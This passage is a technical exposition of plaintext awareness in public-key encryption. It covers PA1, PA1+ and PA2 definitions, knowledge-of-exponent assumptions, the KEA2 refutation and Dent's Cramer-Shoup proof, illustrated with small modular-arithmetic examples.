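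The order also explains why PA1 does not obviously follow from PA0. The 1998 proof used one extractor for a series of decryption queries. Under PA0, the extractor for the first query works for a creator that stops after that query. The program that makes the second query includes the first extractor, so it is a different creator and needs a different extractor, and the same happens with each later query. If each extractor takes the square of the running time of its creator, and the first creator runs for T steps, the extractor for the tenth query could take T^1024 steps. When the number of queries grows with k, the total running time may no longer be polynomial. PA1 avoids this by requiring one efficient extractor for all of the creator's queries.

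### From PA1 to IND-CCA1

An IND-CCA1 attacker has a decryption oracle only in its first stage, before it receives the challenge ciphertext. The reduction treats that stage as a ciphertext creator that outputs the public key, the two messages and any state saved for the second stage. The reduction chooses the attacker's coins, so it can give them to the extractor, which answers the decryption queries while the first stage runs. The reduction then passes m0 and m1 to the IND-CPA challenger, runs the second stage on the challenge ciphertext and outputs the attacker's guess.

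The distinguisher is needed to show that the attacker wins about as often with the extractor as with a real oracle. One possible distinguisher takes the output of the attacker's first stage, encrypts m0 or m1 at random, runs the second stage on the result, and outputs 1 if the attacker's guess is right. It therefore outputs 1 exactly as often as the attacker wins. If the attacker did noticeably worse with the extractor, this distinguisher would have a noticeable advantage, which PA1 rules out.

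The argument does not extend to IND-CCA2, because PA1 does not cover adversaries that receive, partway through the attack, a ciphertext created with someone else's random coins.

### PA2 and the plaintext creator

The 1998 definition handled overheard ciphertexts by adding an encryption oracle and hiding from the extractor which messages the creator sent to the oracle. This does not work under the 2004 definition, because the extractor has the creator's coins and can rerun the creator to recover those messages. Birkett proved that a version with a plain encryption oracle, even combined with IND-CPA security, does not give IND-CCA2 security. Such an oracle does not model the attacker's ignorance of which message the challenge ciphertext contains.

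Bellare and Palacio therefore added another program, the plaintext creator. The ciphertext creator sends a string to the plaintext creator, which may use the string and its own random coins to choose a message. The experiment encrypts the message, returns the ciphertext to the ciphertext creator and adds it to a list. The extractor receives the list but not the messages or the plaintext creator's coins. The ciphertext creator may not submit anything on the list for decryption. A scheme is PA2 if every ciphertext creator has an extractor that succeeds for every plaintext creator and every distinguisher.

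As Birkett and Dent point out, the proof that PA2 and IND-CPA security give IND-CCA2 security uses only two plaintext creators. Both receive the pair (m0, m1). P0 always returns m0, and P1 always returns m1. An IND-CCA2 attacker becomes a ciphertext creator that calls the encryption oracle once, for its challenge, and the proof compares four games:

- The real game with m0 in the challenge is indistinguishable from the fake game with P0, because the scheme is PA2.
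- The fake game with P0 is indistinguishable from the fake game with P1, because the scheme is IND-CPA secure and neither game uses the private key.
- The fake game with P1 is indistinguishable from the real game with m1, again because the scheme is PA2.

The attacker therefore cannot tell m0 from m1, even with a real decryption oracle. The middle comparison works only if both fake games use the same extractor, so the definition fixes the extractor before the plaintext creator is chosen.

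Birkett and Dent report that an earlier version of this work wrongly claimed that one plaintext creator was enough. This creator flips a coin at the start and then always returns the first message or always the second. Their counterexample takes a secure scheme and adds to every ciphertext a bit that decryption ignores, which makes the scheme as easy to attack as the version of OAEP with an extra bit. An extractor can still pass the test with the single creator. It reruns the creator to find m0 and m1, flips its own coin, and always answers with the message it picked. It is wrong half the time, but the encryption hides the creator's choice, so the errors go undetected. Testing P0 and P1 separately defeats this extractor, because it would have to return m0 in one case and m1 in the other without being able to tell the cases apart.

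Full PA2 allows much more elaborate plaintext creators than these two. Birkett and Dent proved that the extra generality makes no difference for schemes that are IND-CPA secure and hide the length of the message. It can matter a great deal for other schemes. Isamu Teranishi and Wakaha Ogata proved that a PA2 scheme is IND-CPA secure, and so IND-CCA2 secure, if recovering a whole random message from its ciphertext is infeasible. Birkett adapted their method to show that no encryption scheme that accepts arbitrarily long messages can be PA2.

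A plaintext creator can signal to the ciphertext creator through message lengths. It encrypts a random message privately, then sends the bits of that ciphertext by answering each request with a short message for a 0 and a long one for a 1. The ciphertext creator recovers the bits from the lengths of the ciphertexts it receives and submits the reconstructed ciphertext for decryption. The rules allow this because the ciphertext is not on the list of those it received, but the extractor would have to decrypt an honest encryption of a random message without the coins used to create it. This excludes most hybrid schemes, which use public-key encryption to send a key and a symmetric cipher to encrypt a message of any length, unless their designers limit the length.

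Bellare and Palacio did not prove that any scheme is PA2. In 2006, Dent proved that Cramer-Shoup encryption is PA2, using an intermediate notion called PA1+.

### Damgård's scheme in small numbers

Bellare and Palacio proved two schemes PA1. One is a variant of ElGamal encryption that Ivan Damgård published in 1991. In ElGamal encryption, the sender multiplies the message by a number that only the sender and the recipient can compute. Every pair of numbers from the right set is a valid ciphertext, so anyone can make one without knowing what it contains. Damgård added a third number to each ciphertext as a check.

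Desmedt and Phan (2008), in *A CCA Secure Hybrid Damgård’s ElGamal Encryption*, describe the scheme in full. All arithmetic takes place among the powers of a base g, and the number of distinct powers is a prime q. The recipient picks secret exponents w and x and publishes W = g^w and X = g^x. To encrypt M, which must be one of the powers of g, the sender picks a random y and sends

(g^y, W^y, X^y · M).

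The recipient raises the first component to the power w and rejects the ciphertext unless the result equals the second component. If the check succeeds, the recipient raises the first component to the power x, which gives X^y, and divides the third component by it.

For a toy version, work modulo 23 with g = 2. The powers of 2 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18, so q = 11. Let w = 3 and x = 5, which gives W = 2^3 = 8 and X = 2^5 = 32, or 9 after subtracting 23. A sender with the message M = 3 picks y = 4 and computes:

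- 2^4 = 16
- 8^4 = 4096, which leaves remainder 2
- 9^4 = 6561, which leaves remainder 6, and 6 · 3 = 18

The ciphertext is (16, 2, 18). The recipient computes 16^3 = 4096, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23 and so matches the second component. The recipient then computes 16^5, which leaves a remainder of 6, and recovers the message as 18/6 = 3.

A plaintext extractor does not have the secret exponents 3 and 5. But if it can find y = 4 in the creator's computation, it can confirm that 2^4 = 16 and 8^4 = 2, compute 9^4 = 6, and divide 18 by 6. So its whole task is to extract y. A creator that picks the first two components at random from the eleven powers has a one in eleven chance of passing the check. At realistic sizes, q has hundreds of bits and the chance is negligible.

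The check does not involve the third component. Someone who overhears (16, 2, 18) can double the 18 to get 36, which is 13 modulo 23. The new ciphertext (16, 2, 13) is still valid and decrypts to 13/6 = 6, because 6 · 6 = 36 leaves 13. An attacker in the IND-CCA2 game can do this to the challenge ciphertext, submit the result for decryption and halve the answer to recover the message. The scheme is IND-CPA secure under the standard assumption that nobody can efficiently tell X^y from a random power of g after seeing g, X and g^y. If it were also PA2, it would be IND-CCA2 secure, so the doubling attack shows that it is not PA2.

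The extractor cannot recover the plaintext from the eavesdropper's computation, which contains neither y nor M, only an instruction to double a number. To answer 6, it would have to decrypt the overheard ciphertext. PA1 is unaffected because the creator in that experiment makes every ciphertext itself. A creator that doubles the last component of its own ciphertext has already used y.

### The assumption about exponents

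Extracting y is the only difficult step, and the proof relies on the Diffie-Hellman knowledge (DHK) assumption to do it. Roughly, the assumption is that anyone who receives g and W and outputs a pair (g^u, W^u) must know u. Damgård introduced it informally in 1991. One way to make such a pair is to pick u and raise both g and W to the power u. Someone who picked the first component in another way, without learning u, would have to compute g^(uw) from g^u and W = g^w. This is the Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible in suitable groups.

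Bellare and Palacio turned the idea into a game. An adversary receives g and W and submits pairs to an extractor that has the same inputs and random coins. The adversary wins if it submits a pair of the form (g^u, W^u) and the extractor fails to return u. The assumption is that every efficient adversary has an efficient extractor against which it wins with negligible probability. The version called DHK0 allows the adversary only one pair, while DHK1 allows many and lets it see each answer before choosing the next pair. Bellare and Palacio proved that Damgård's scheme is PA0 under DHK0 and PA1 under DHK1. The same holds for their other example, a simplified "lite" form of Cramer-Shoup encryption. They described Damgård's scheme as the most efficient one then known with a proof of IND-CCA1 security.

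A ciphertext creator receives both W and X, but the assumption covers only adversaries that receive W alone, so the adversary in the proof has to produce X from its own coins. It can do this by squaring a random number. It must not pick x and compute g^x, because its extractor would then receive x, which is half of the private key. Modulo 23, for example, the squares are exactly the eleven powers of 2, so squaring 3 gives X = 9 without using the exponent 5. The plaintext extractor starts from X = 9, takes a square root and adds it to the recorded coins. Square roots modulo a prime are easy to compute, even when discrete logarithms are hard.

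The restriction to g and W also matters because someone who overhears a proper pair can make another from it. Given (16, 2), an eavesdropper can square both components, then multiply the first by g = 2 and the second by W = 8. This gives (6, 9), which is proper because 6^3 = 216 leaves remainder 9 modulo 23. Its exponent is 2 · 4 + 1 = 9, which the eavesdropper does not know.

Desmedt and Phan therefore used an extended assumption, under which an adversary that starts with one proper pair (B, C) and outputs another must know numbers s and t such that the new pair is (B^s · g^t, C^s · W^t). They used this, DHK and some more conventional assumptions to prove IND-CCA2 security for a hybrid version of Damgård's scheme. The hybrid scheme hashes X^y to obtain a key for a symmetric cipher that detects tampering, so doubling the last component no longer helps an attacker. Encryption takes one fewer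 exponentiation than in the Kurosawa-Desmedt scheme, which they considered the most efficient standard-model scheme at the time.

### Whether the proof assumes its conclusion

DHK1 is very similar to the claim that Damgård's scheme is PA1. Both assert that for every program that produces a certain kind of object, a second program can use the first one's coins to recover the secret behind that object, which is an exponent in DHK1 and a plaintext in PA1. The proof gets from DHK1 to PA1 by a short calculation with the public key. It is fair to object that the proof assumes the kind of knowledge it was supposed to establish.

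The assumption is somewhat stronger than the conclusion requires. An extractor needs only X^y to recover M, but DHK1 gives it y itself. If a creator could know X^y without knowing y, the assumption would be false, but the scheme might still be plaintext aware. The proof therefore derives knowledge of a message from knowledge of an exponent, not from anything more basic.

This is still useful because the assumption is about pairs of powers, not messages, decryption or attackers who eavesdrop on ciphertexts. Cryptographers can study it on its own, and it also supports other schemes and some zero-knowledge protocols. If it turns out to be false, they will know which results to withdraw.

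The security that plaintext awareness was meant to deliver has also been proved by other means. Desmedt, Lipmaa and Phan (2008), in *Hybrid Damgård Is CCA1-Secure under the DDH Assumption*, note that Kristian Gjøsteen proved Damgård's scheme IND-CCA1 secure in 2006 under a more standard assumption, though still a new and strong one. They proved the same level of security for a hybrid variant without any knowledge assumption. The circularity objection therefore has little force against the claim that these schemes resist lunchtime attacks, but much more against the claim that their attackers know their plaintexts, which the IND-CCA1 proofs do not address. In 2006 Dent described whether plaintext awareness can be proved under weaker assumptions as a major open problem.

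### Assumptions that no simple challenge can test

In 2003, Naor raised a different complaint in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*. Naor imagined a cryptographer, Alice, who announces a new signature scheme and rests its security on an assumption hardly different from "this scheme is secure". To separate such assumptions from better ones, Naor proposed grading assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false.

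The assumption that factoring is hard would be easy to refute if it were false. A sceptic can publish a product of two large primes and check any factors sent back by multiplying them. Other assumptions involve an attacker that requests many examples while it runs, so a published puzzle is not enough and the sceptic has to run the attacker's program. Naor ranks these assumptions lower but still calls them "somewhat falsifiable".

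The assumption about exponents fits into none of Naor's categories. Suppose a sceptic publishes g = 2 and W = 8, and someone replies with (16, 2). The pair is proper, but it does not refute the assumption, since the respondent may have started with the exponent 4. To refute it, the respondent would have to show that no efficient program given the respondent's code and coins could find the exponent. There are infinitely many candidate programs, so testing them one by one could not rule them all out.

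Naor considered a security proof interesting when it bases a hard-to-falsify requirement on an easy-to-falsify assumption. The proof that Damgård's scheme satisfies PA1 does not meet this standard, because PA1 has the same "for every creator there is an extractor" form as the assumption the proof relies on.

### The refutation of a related assumption

Bellare and Palacio, in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, replied by refuting one assumption of this form, which they called KEA2. Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka had introduced it to build a three-message zero-knowledge protocol. In KEA2 the adversary receives g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), and outputs a pair (C, C^b). Hada and Tanaka saw two ways to do this. The adversary can pick c and raise either g and g^b or g^a and g^(ab) to that power. KEA2 therefore asserts that the adversary must know a c for which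 C = g^c or C = (g^a)^c.

This does not account for combining the two methods. The adversary that Bellare and Palacio constructed outputs C = g · g^a and C^b = g^b · g^(ab). In the group modulo 23, let g = 2, a = 4 and b = 3, so that the adversary receives g = 2, g^a = 16, g^b = 8 and g^(ab) = 2. It outputs 2 · 16, which is 9 modulo 23, and 8 · 2 = 16. The pair is correct because 9^3 = 729, which is 16 modulo 23. The adversary only multiplied the numbers it received, and it does not appear to know an exponent of either kind.

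To show that no extractor could find one, they turned a hypothetical extractor into a method for computing discrete logarithms:

- If the extractor returns c with 2^c = 9, then c = 5, and a = c − 1 = 4.
- If it returns c with 16^c = 9, then c = 4, and a is the inverse of c − 1 modulo 11. The inverse of 3 is 4, because 3 · 4 = 12 leaves 1.

Either answer is enough to compute a, the discrete logarithm of 16. Someone who wants the logarithm of any other power of g can choose b, prepare the four inputs and run the extractor in the same way. If discrete logarithms are hard to compute, no such extractor exists and KEA2 is false.

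Bellare and Palacio replaced KEA2 with KEA3, which allows the combination. After fixing a small bug in the protocol, they used KEA3 to recover Hada and Tanaka's result. KEA3 also implies Damgård's original assumption, in which they found no weakness. Desmedt and Phan later based their extended assumption on KEA3.

The refutation answers part of Naor's complaint, since it shows that a mathematical proof can sometimes refute such an assumption without a public challenge. But it also gives some reason to doubt how people arrive at these assumptions. Hada and Tanaka listed what seemed to be the only ways to produce a certain pair, and missed one that takes two multiplications. Damgård's assumption also depends on a judgment that there is only one way to produce such a pair, although the adversary has fewer numbers to combine.

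Another criticism is that the assumption requires someone to reverse engineer an arbitrary program. Bellare and Palacio accepted this as valid and said that their refutation had no bearing on it. Most cryptographic assumptions are claims that no efficient program can do something, so a faster algorithm can only hurt them. The DHK assumption is instead a claim that certain efficient programs exist. If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, an extractor could obtain u directly from g^u, and the assumption would be true, but it would be useless because anyone could read the messages.

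### Generic groups and later evidence

Dent (2006), in *The Hardness of the DHK Problem in the Generic Group Model*, proved that the assumption holds if the adversary treats the group as a black box. In this model the adversary sees random labels in place of numbers and must ask an oracle to multiply two elements. Dent believed this was the first evidence for or against the assumption.

It is easy to see why the model helps. An adversary that starts with g and W can make only products of these, so an observer of its requests can write each element it makes as g^i · W^j with known i and j. Suppose it outputs the elements g^i · W^j and g^m · W^n. They form a proper pair only if the second is the first raised to the power w, which means

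j·w² + (i − n)·w − m ≡ 0 (mod q).

Unless all three coefficients are zero, at most two values of w satisfy this equation, so a random w satisfies it with probability at most 2/q. If all three are zero, then j = 0 and the first element is g^i, so the observer has found the exponent.

But this extractor, like the OAEP extractor, works by reading a list of oracle requests. The 2004 definition removed that list, yet the main evidence for its assumption relies on another form of it. A real program computes directly on the numbers, without sending its multiplications to an oracle. Some contrived problems are also provably hard when group elements have random labels but easy with any specific way of writing the elements. The generic proof rules out simple oversights like the one in KEA2, but not an adversary that exploits how a particular group represents its elements.

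By 2025 Damgård's assumption had gone more than thirty years without a published refutation, and assumptions of its kind had found a much larger use in succinct proofs, which are short certificates that a long computation was done correctly. Some blockchains depend on these proofs. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved in 2011 that no black-box reduction can base the security of non-interactive succinct proofs on a falsifiable assumption. Their result gives cryptographers a reason to tolerate knowledge assumptions in that field, but not to think them true. Many now work in the algebraic group model, which in effect makes the disputed knowledge part of the definition of an attacker. It requires an attacker to accompany every group element it outputs with exponents that express it in terms of the elements it received.

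A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, so designers who want to protect against one have looked for knowledge assumptions about lattices. In 2011 Jake Loftus, Alexander May, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren used such an assumption to prove that a lattice-based scheme is PA1, even though the scheme allows computation on encrypted data and so cannot be IND-CCA2 secure.

Later assumptions based on lattices have been attacked. In 2023, Hoeteck Wee and David Wu described a heuristic attack on one that other cryptographers had proposed the year before. Another family concerns learning with errors, where an instance is a matrix A and a vector b = As + e, with a secret vector s and a vector e of small errors. The assumption is that anyone who produces a valid instance must know s, because valid instances are so rare among all possible vectors b that it seems necessary to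 choose s and e first. In 2024, Thomas Debris-Alazard, Pouria Fallahpour and Damien Stehlé showed that a quantum computer can efficiently produce valid instances without knowing s, provided that learning with errors is hard. Their algorithm invalidates the assumption behind several succinct proof systems, but does not break the systems themselves. As of 2026, the lattice versions therefore have weaker support than Damgård's original, specifically against the quantum attackers they were meant to withstand.

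## The proof that Cramer-Shoup encryption is plaintext aware

Bellare and Palacio defined PA2 but could not show that any scheme met it. They thought Cramer-Shoup encryption was a very likely candidate, and in August 2005 Dent circulated a proof that they were right. He withdrew one of its central theorems because the proof of that theorem was faulty, and the version published in 2006 relies instead on a new notion called PA1+.

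PA2 is hard to achieve because the ciphertext creator can overhear other people's ciphertexts. Damgård's scheme is not PA2, because an eavesdropper can alter someone else's ciphertext by doubling its last component. A PA2 scheme that hides its messages must make such alterations infeasible. The extractor must also work when the creator holds ciphertexts that neither it nor the extractor can decrypt.

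### The component that prevents tampering

Dent works with a hybrid version of Cramer-Shoup. A key encapsulation mechanism sends a fresh random key K, and a symmetric cipher that detects tampering uses K to encrypt the message. The arithmetic again takes place among the powers of a base g, and the number of distinct powers is a prime q. The recipient picks secret exponents w, x, y and z and publishes W = g^w, X = g^x, Y = g^y and Z = g^z. The sender picks a random exponent u and computes:

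- A = g^u and Â = W^u
- v = Hash(A, Â), a number below q
- D = X^u · Y^(uv)
- K, which a public function derives from A and Z^u

The encapsulation is (A, Â, D). The recipient does not know u but can check that Â = A^w and D = A^(x+yv), and can compute Z^u as A^z.

A and Â are the same pair as in Damgård's scheme. D is new and depends on the pair's hash value. Take g = 2 modulo 23 again, with w = 3, x = 5, y = 2 and z = 6, so that W = 8, X = 9, Y = 4 and Z = 18. A sender who picks u = 4 gets A = 16 and Â = 2, as in the earlier example. If this pair has the hash value 7, then D = 9^4 · 4^28 = 6 · 2 = 12. The recipient gets the same number by raising 16 to the power 5 + 2 · 7 = 19.

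An eavesdropper can still turn (16, 2) into another proper pair, (6, 9), by squaring both components and multiplying them by g and W. The corresponding change to D gives 12² · 9 · 4^7 = 18, which would be correct if the new pair also had the hash value 7. If its hash value is 5, the recipient expects 6^(5 + 2·5) = 8 and rejects the ciphertext. To change 18 to 8, the eavesdropper would have to multiply by a power of Y that depends on the new pair's unknown exponent. The hash function must therefore make it infeasible to find a second pair with the same hash value as a given random pair.

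### Replacing overheard ciphertexts with random bits

Dent's main idea is that if a scheme's ciphertexts look random, then overhearing them is no more useful to the creator than receiving random data. He calls a scheme simulatable if it has two efficient programs, f and f⁻¹, with these properties:

- f turns a string of random bits into something that looks like a ciphertext. No efficient attacker can distinguish its outputs from real encryptions, even with a decryption oracle for all other ciphertexts.
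- f⁻¹ turns a ciphertext C back into a string of bits. Applying f to that string gives exactly C, and f⁻¹(f(r)) looks like a random string if r is random.

For Cramer-Shoup, f outputs three random powers of g, followed by random bits in place of the symmetric ciphertext. In the toy group, three random powers pass the recipient's two checks one time in 121, and at realistic sizes they almost never do. But an onlooker without the private key cannot tell that they are wrong. The security of ElGamal encryption relies on the assumption that it is hard to distinguish W^u from a random power of g, given g, W and g^u, and the same assumption makes D look random. The argument is harder when the attacker has a decryption oracle, and for that case Dent uses a lemma from Cramer and Shoup's security proof.

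The function f cannot compute a power of g as g^r, because f⁻¹ would then have to find discrete logarithms. Dent instead uses a prime p = 2q + 1, so that half of the nonzero numbers modulo p are powers of g. His f cuts the random string into blocks, reads each as a number modulo p, and outputs the first one that is a power of g. To invert this, f⁻¹ tosses a coin for each block until it gets heads. For each tails, it writes a number that is not a power of g. At the first heads, it writes the element it was given, and it then fills the remaining blocks at random. The resulting sequence does not show that the element was placed there deliberately. For example, with p = 23 and g = 2, f⁻¹ might turn 9 into the blocks 5, 7, 9, 14, because 5 and 7 are not powers of 2.

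With these programs, Dent can convert any creator in the PA2 game into one that overhears no ciphertexts. The new creator runs the old one and, whenever the old one requests a ciphertext, draws a fresh random string r and supplies f(r). Any extractor for the new creator also works for the old one, provided that f⁻¹ is first applied to each overheard ciphertext and the result is given to the extractor as random bits that the new creator drew. The plaintext creator, the program that chose the overheard messages, no longer matters because f(r) does not depend on any message.

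### Coins that the extractor cannot foresee

The first version of the proof included a theorem that every simulatable PA1 scheme is PA2. It assumed that PA1 could provide the new creator's extractor. In April 2006 Dent withdrew the theorem because its proof contained a "subtle, but substantial error". The repaired theorem assumes PA1+ instead, so the error probably involved the difference between the two notions.

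Under PA1, a creator has all its random coins before it starts, and the extractor sees all of them and can therefore predict everything the creator will do with an answer before giving it. The new creator in Dent's construction draws random strings while it runs, so its extractor must answer the early queries without seeing the later strings. PA1+ covers this case by giving the creator a randomness oracle, which supplies fresh random bits on request, and showing the extractor only the bits drawn so far.

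Suppose a creator encrypts a message, submits the ciphertext for decryption, then tosses a coin to decide which half of the answer to check, and outputs only whether that half was right. A PA1 extractor can read the result of the toss in advance, so it can return nonsense in the other half without being detected. A PA1+ extractor cannot, so it has to get both halves right or the creator will detect the error half the time.

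Birkett and Dent compare the PA1 extractor to a cheat in a cut-and-choose proof. In such a proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a number y has a square root x modulo N, without revealing x. The prover picks random numbers r1, r2, ... and sends their squares R1, R2, .... The verifier replies with one random bit for each square. If the bit is 0, the prover returns the square root r. If it is 1, the prover returns r · x, whose square the verifier can check against R · y.

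If y has no square root, no prover can answer both possible bits for the same R, so a cheating prover passes each round with probability at most one half. Its chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion. But a cheating prover that knows the bits in advance always succeeds. Suppose y is 2, which has no square root modulo 15, and the prover knows that the bit will be 1. It can first pick 7 as its answer. The square of 7 is 49, which leaves remainder 4, so the prover sends R = 2, even though this R has no square root either. The verifier then asks for a square root of R · y = 2 · 2 = 4, and accepts when the prover returns 7.

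The creator corresponds to this verifier, and the extractor corresponds to the cheat. An extractor that can read all future coins has an unfair advantage in a test of what the creator knows, because it could satisfy the creator without recovering the message.

Computer scientists model a randomised program either as reading random bits from a tape written in advance or as tossing coins when it needs them. The choice usually makes no difference, because no other program reads the bits that the first one hasn't reached. In a definition of plaintext awareness, however, another program does read them, and Birkett and Dent point out that the two models then lead to different notions, PA1 for the tape and PA1+ for the coins. PA1+ seems closer to the ordinary idea of knowledge, since what someone knows now should not depend on the result of a coin toss they have yet to make.

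Birkett and Dent proved Dent's conjecture that every scheme that is PA2 and IND-CPA secure is also PA1+. Their proof uses overheard ciphertexts as a source of randomness, since each one is encrypted with fresh coins. A creator can ask for encryptions of a fixed message and hash each one to an unpredictable bit. They convert an extractor for this creator into a PA1+ extractor by reversing the process. For each random bit that the PA1+ creator has drawn, the PA1+ extractor encrypts the fixed message repeatedly until a ciphertext hashes to that bit, which takes about two attempts on average.

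### How the extractor finds the key

To show that Cramer-Shoup is PA1+, Dent uses the DHK assumption, which says roughly that anyone who outputs a proper pair (g^u, W^u) must know u. When the creator submits an encapsulation (A, Â, D), the plaintext extractor takes these steps:

1. It gives the pair (A, Â) and the creator's coins to the extractor that the DHK assumption provides, and receives u. If it receives no exponent, it rejects the ciphertext.
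2. It computes v = Hash(A, Â) and checks that A = g^u, Â = W^u and D = X^u · Y^(uv).
3. It computes Z^u, derives K from it and decrypts the message.

In the toy example, the extractor finds u = 4, confirms the three components and computes 18^4 = 4, the same value the recipient gets by raising A to the secret power z. As in the proof for Damgård's scheme, the DHK assumption covers only adversaries that receive g and W. The extractor therefore applies the inverse program to X, Y and Z and adds the resulting strings to the recorded coins, as if the creator had generated those numbers itself.

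The DHK assumption gives its extractor all the adversary's coins at the start, but a PA1+ extractor has only the coins drawn so far. Dent thought this did not matter because the DHK extractor must return exactly u, and a proper pair has only one correct exponent, so knowing future coins would not make a wrong answer acceptable. Birkett and Dent later judged that the proof had not dealt adequately with the mismatch. Their plaintext extractor chooses the missing future bits at random and runs the DHK extractor on them. By the next query, the creator may have drawn real bits that differ from the invented ones, which makes the DHK extractor's memory of the earlier run invalid. The plaintext extractor therefore discards that memory, invents new future bits and starts again from the first ciphertext. For 1,000 ciphertexts, this takes 500,500 extractions instead of 1,000, which is still efficient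 in the sense the definition requires.

Their 2014 paper also corrects two smaller errors in the 2006 proof. One concerned how closely the output of the group's function f must resemble a random element, and it made no practical difference because the usual groups meet the stricter requirement. The result still holds, now with a third proof.

### A proof of existence

The result does not help prove Cramer-Shoup secure, because every simulatable scheme is already IND-CCA2 secure. Suppose we replace the challenge ciphertext in the IND-CCA2 game with f(r) for a random r. By the definition of simulatability, the attacker cannot detect the replacement, even with its decryption oracle, so it wins about as often as before. But f(r) does not depend on which of the two messages was chosen, so the attacker can only guess, and wins half the time.

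Birkett and Dent credit Martijn Stam with noticing this, in correspondence from 2005. Dent concedes that if plaintext awareness is meant to make security proofs easier, the results "are of little use". Cramer and Shoup's own security proof requires only standard assumptions about the group and the hash functions, while the proof of PA2 also requires the DHK assumption.

Dent offered the result as evidence that PA2 schemes exist. Until then, nobody could rule out that the definition was too strict for any useful scheme to meet. The result also gives some support to protocols that need plaintext awareness for its own sake, such as the deniable key exchange SKEME. Others have used the method to show that a wider family of schemes related to Cramer-Shoup is PA2, including the Kurosawa-Desmedt scheme. In 2014 Birkett and Dent reported that every scheme known to be PA2 belonged to this family,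 and that nobody had found a way to prove PA2 without simulatability.

Weaker forms of plaintext awareness and simulatability can still be useful together. In 2014 Dana Dachman-Soled built an IND-CCA2 secure scheme from one that is weakly simulatable and remains PA1 with several public keys. Matsuda and Hanaoka, in *Trading Plaintext-Awareness for Simulatability to Achieve Chosen Ciphertext Security*, noted that plaintext awareness is usually considered a strong requirement and that its multi-key version is poorly understood. As their title indicates, they looked for a construction that relies less on plaintext awareness and more on simulatability.

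### The simplification that failed

PA2 requires an extractor to succeed no matter which program chooses the overheard messages. In 2008, in *Relations Among Notions of Plaintext Awareness*, Birkett and Dent proposed a simpler notion, PA2I, in which the only such program takes two messages and returns one of them at random. They claimed that PA2I was equivalent to PA2 for IND-CPA secure schemes with messages of bounded length. One step of their proof relied on PA2I and IND-CPA security together implying IND-CCA2 security, a claim they attributed to Bellare and Palacio's original argument.

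In 2014 they retracted that claim because of the counterexample in the previous section, a scheme in which every ciphertext carries an extra bit that decryption ignores. The scheme satisfies PA2I with an extractor that only guesses between the two messages, but it is not IND-CCA2 secure.

PA2I looks like a direct description of the IND-CCA2 game, where the challenger also encrypts one of two messages at random, but only the IND-CCA2 game checks the attacker's guess against the encrypted message. In the PA2I experiment, the distinguisher sees only the creator's output and does not learn which message was encrypted, so a consistent wrong answer goes undetected. The replacement notion, 2PA2, tests the extractor separately with P0 and P1, the two plaintext creators from the previous section.

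Part of the simplification still holds for schemes that are already IND-CCA2 secure and hide the length of their messages. Birkett and Dent proved that any single fixed program for choosing the messages is enough to test such a scheme for PA2, even one that always returns the same message. The creator cannot learn anything about the overheard messages, so it makes no difference which program chose them.

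### Hiding everything or almost nothing

A scheme can be PA2 without hiding its messages. Teranishi and Ogata, in *Relationship between Standard Model Plaintext Awareness and Message Hiding*, give the example of a scheme that encrypts each message as itself. This scheme hides nothing, but it is PA2 in the strictest sense because the extractor can read the message directly from the ciphertext.

Teranishi and Ogata's main theorem is that any one-way PA2 scheme is also IND-CPA secure and therefore IND-CCA2 secure. A scheme is one-way if no efficient attacker can recover the whole of a random message. This is a very weak form of secrecy, since a one-way scheme might reveal half of every message. Teranishi and Ogata call the result the "all-or-nothing" aspect of PA2, because a PA2 scheme is either IND-CCA2 secure or not even one-way.

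The proof supposes that a PA2 scheme leaks something, and uses the leak as a communication channel. If the scheme is not IND-CPA secure, there are two messages, m0 and m1, whose encryptions an efficient program can tell apart somewhat better than by guessing. The plaintext creator and the ciphertext creator use them as follows:

1. The plaintext creator picks a random message M and encrypts it privately, which gives a ciphertext C.
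2. It sends C to the ciphertext creator bit by bit. For each 0 it has the experiment encrypt m0 many times, and for each 1 it has the experiment encrypt m1 many times.
3. The ciphertext creator runs the distinguishing program on the ciphertexts it receives, takes a majority vote for each bit, and reassembles C.
4. It submits C for decryption. The rules allow this because the experiment never issued C itself.

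Even a small leak is enough. If the program outputs 1 for 55 percent of the encryptions of m1 and 45 percent of those of m0, the chance of misreading a bit after 10,000 repetitions is less than one in 10^21.

The extractor must now decrypt C, although it has neither the plaintext creator's coins nor any trace of M in the ciphertext creator's computation. PA2 would allow a wrong answer that nobody could detect, so Teranishi and Ogata add a check. The ciphertext creator sends the answer back to the plaintext creator, which has M and reports through the same channel whether the answer is correct. The ciphertext creator outputs this report, which would expose wrong answers, so the extractor must be right almost every time. Finally, they replace C with a challenge ciphertext whose plaintext is unknown and have the plaintext creator always report success. The extractor cannot detect the substitution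 before it answers, so it decrypts the challenge, and the scheme is not one-way.

The same method, with message lengths as the channel, excludes schemes for messages of unlimited length, as the previous section described. Dent's theorem therefore covers Cramer-Shoup only when all messages have the same length, though shorter messages can be padded to that length. The exclusion probably reveals nothing about what senders know. The ciphertext creator does not know M only because an accomplice chose M and secretly passed it the ciphertext, and most attackers on a network have no such accomplice among the people they eavesdrop on.

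The all-or-nothing result depends on this accomplice, which PA1 lacks. In some groups, given g, X and g^y, it is easy to check whether a number is X^y but apparently hard to compute X^y. Teranishi and Ogata observe that an encryption scheme like Damgård's over such a group can be PA1 and one-way without being IND-CPA secure, because an attacker who suspects a particular message can divide it out of the last component and check whether the result is X^y.

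### Answers that pass for knowledge

Teranishi and Ogata also found a PA2 scheme in which a creator can make a valid ciphertext without knowing what it contains. They take Cramer-Shoup, or any other PA2 scheme that is IND-CPA secure, and add an encryption of a random message to the public key, much as in the 1998 counterexample by Bellare and colleagues. A creator can copy this ciphertext and submit it for decryption. The extractor cannot find the message, but it can answer with a random message of its own, because the encryption hides the real one and no efficient program can tell the difference.

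Under the 1998 definition, the copied ciphertext defeats every extractor, because the answer must match the real decryption. Under the 2004 definition, the modified scheme counts as plaintext aware. The statistical version of PA2, which requires the creator's output to have nearly the same distribution in the real and fake experiments, rules the scheme out again. (The paper's abstract calls the computational version the stronger one, but the proof shows the opposite.)

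This is a defect in PA2 as an account of knowledge. The creator knows nothing about the message it copied, but the definition is still satisfied because this ignorance has no detectable consequence. The defect does not weaken PA2 as a condition for security, because an answer that the attacker could have replaced with a random message does not help the attacker.

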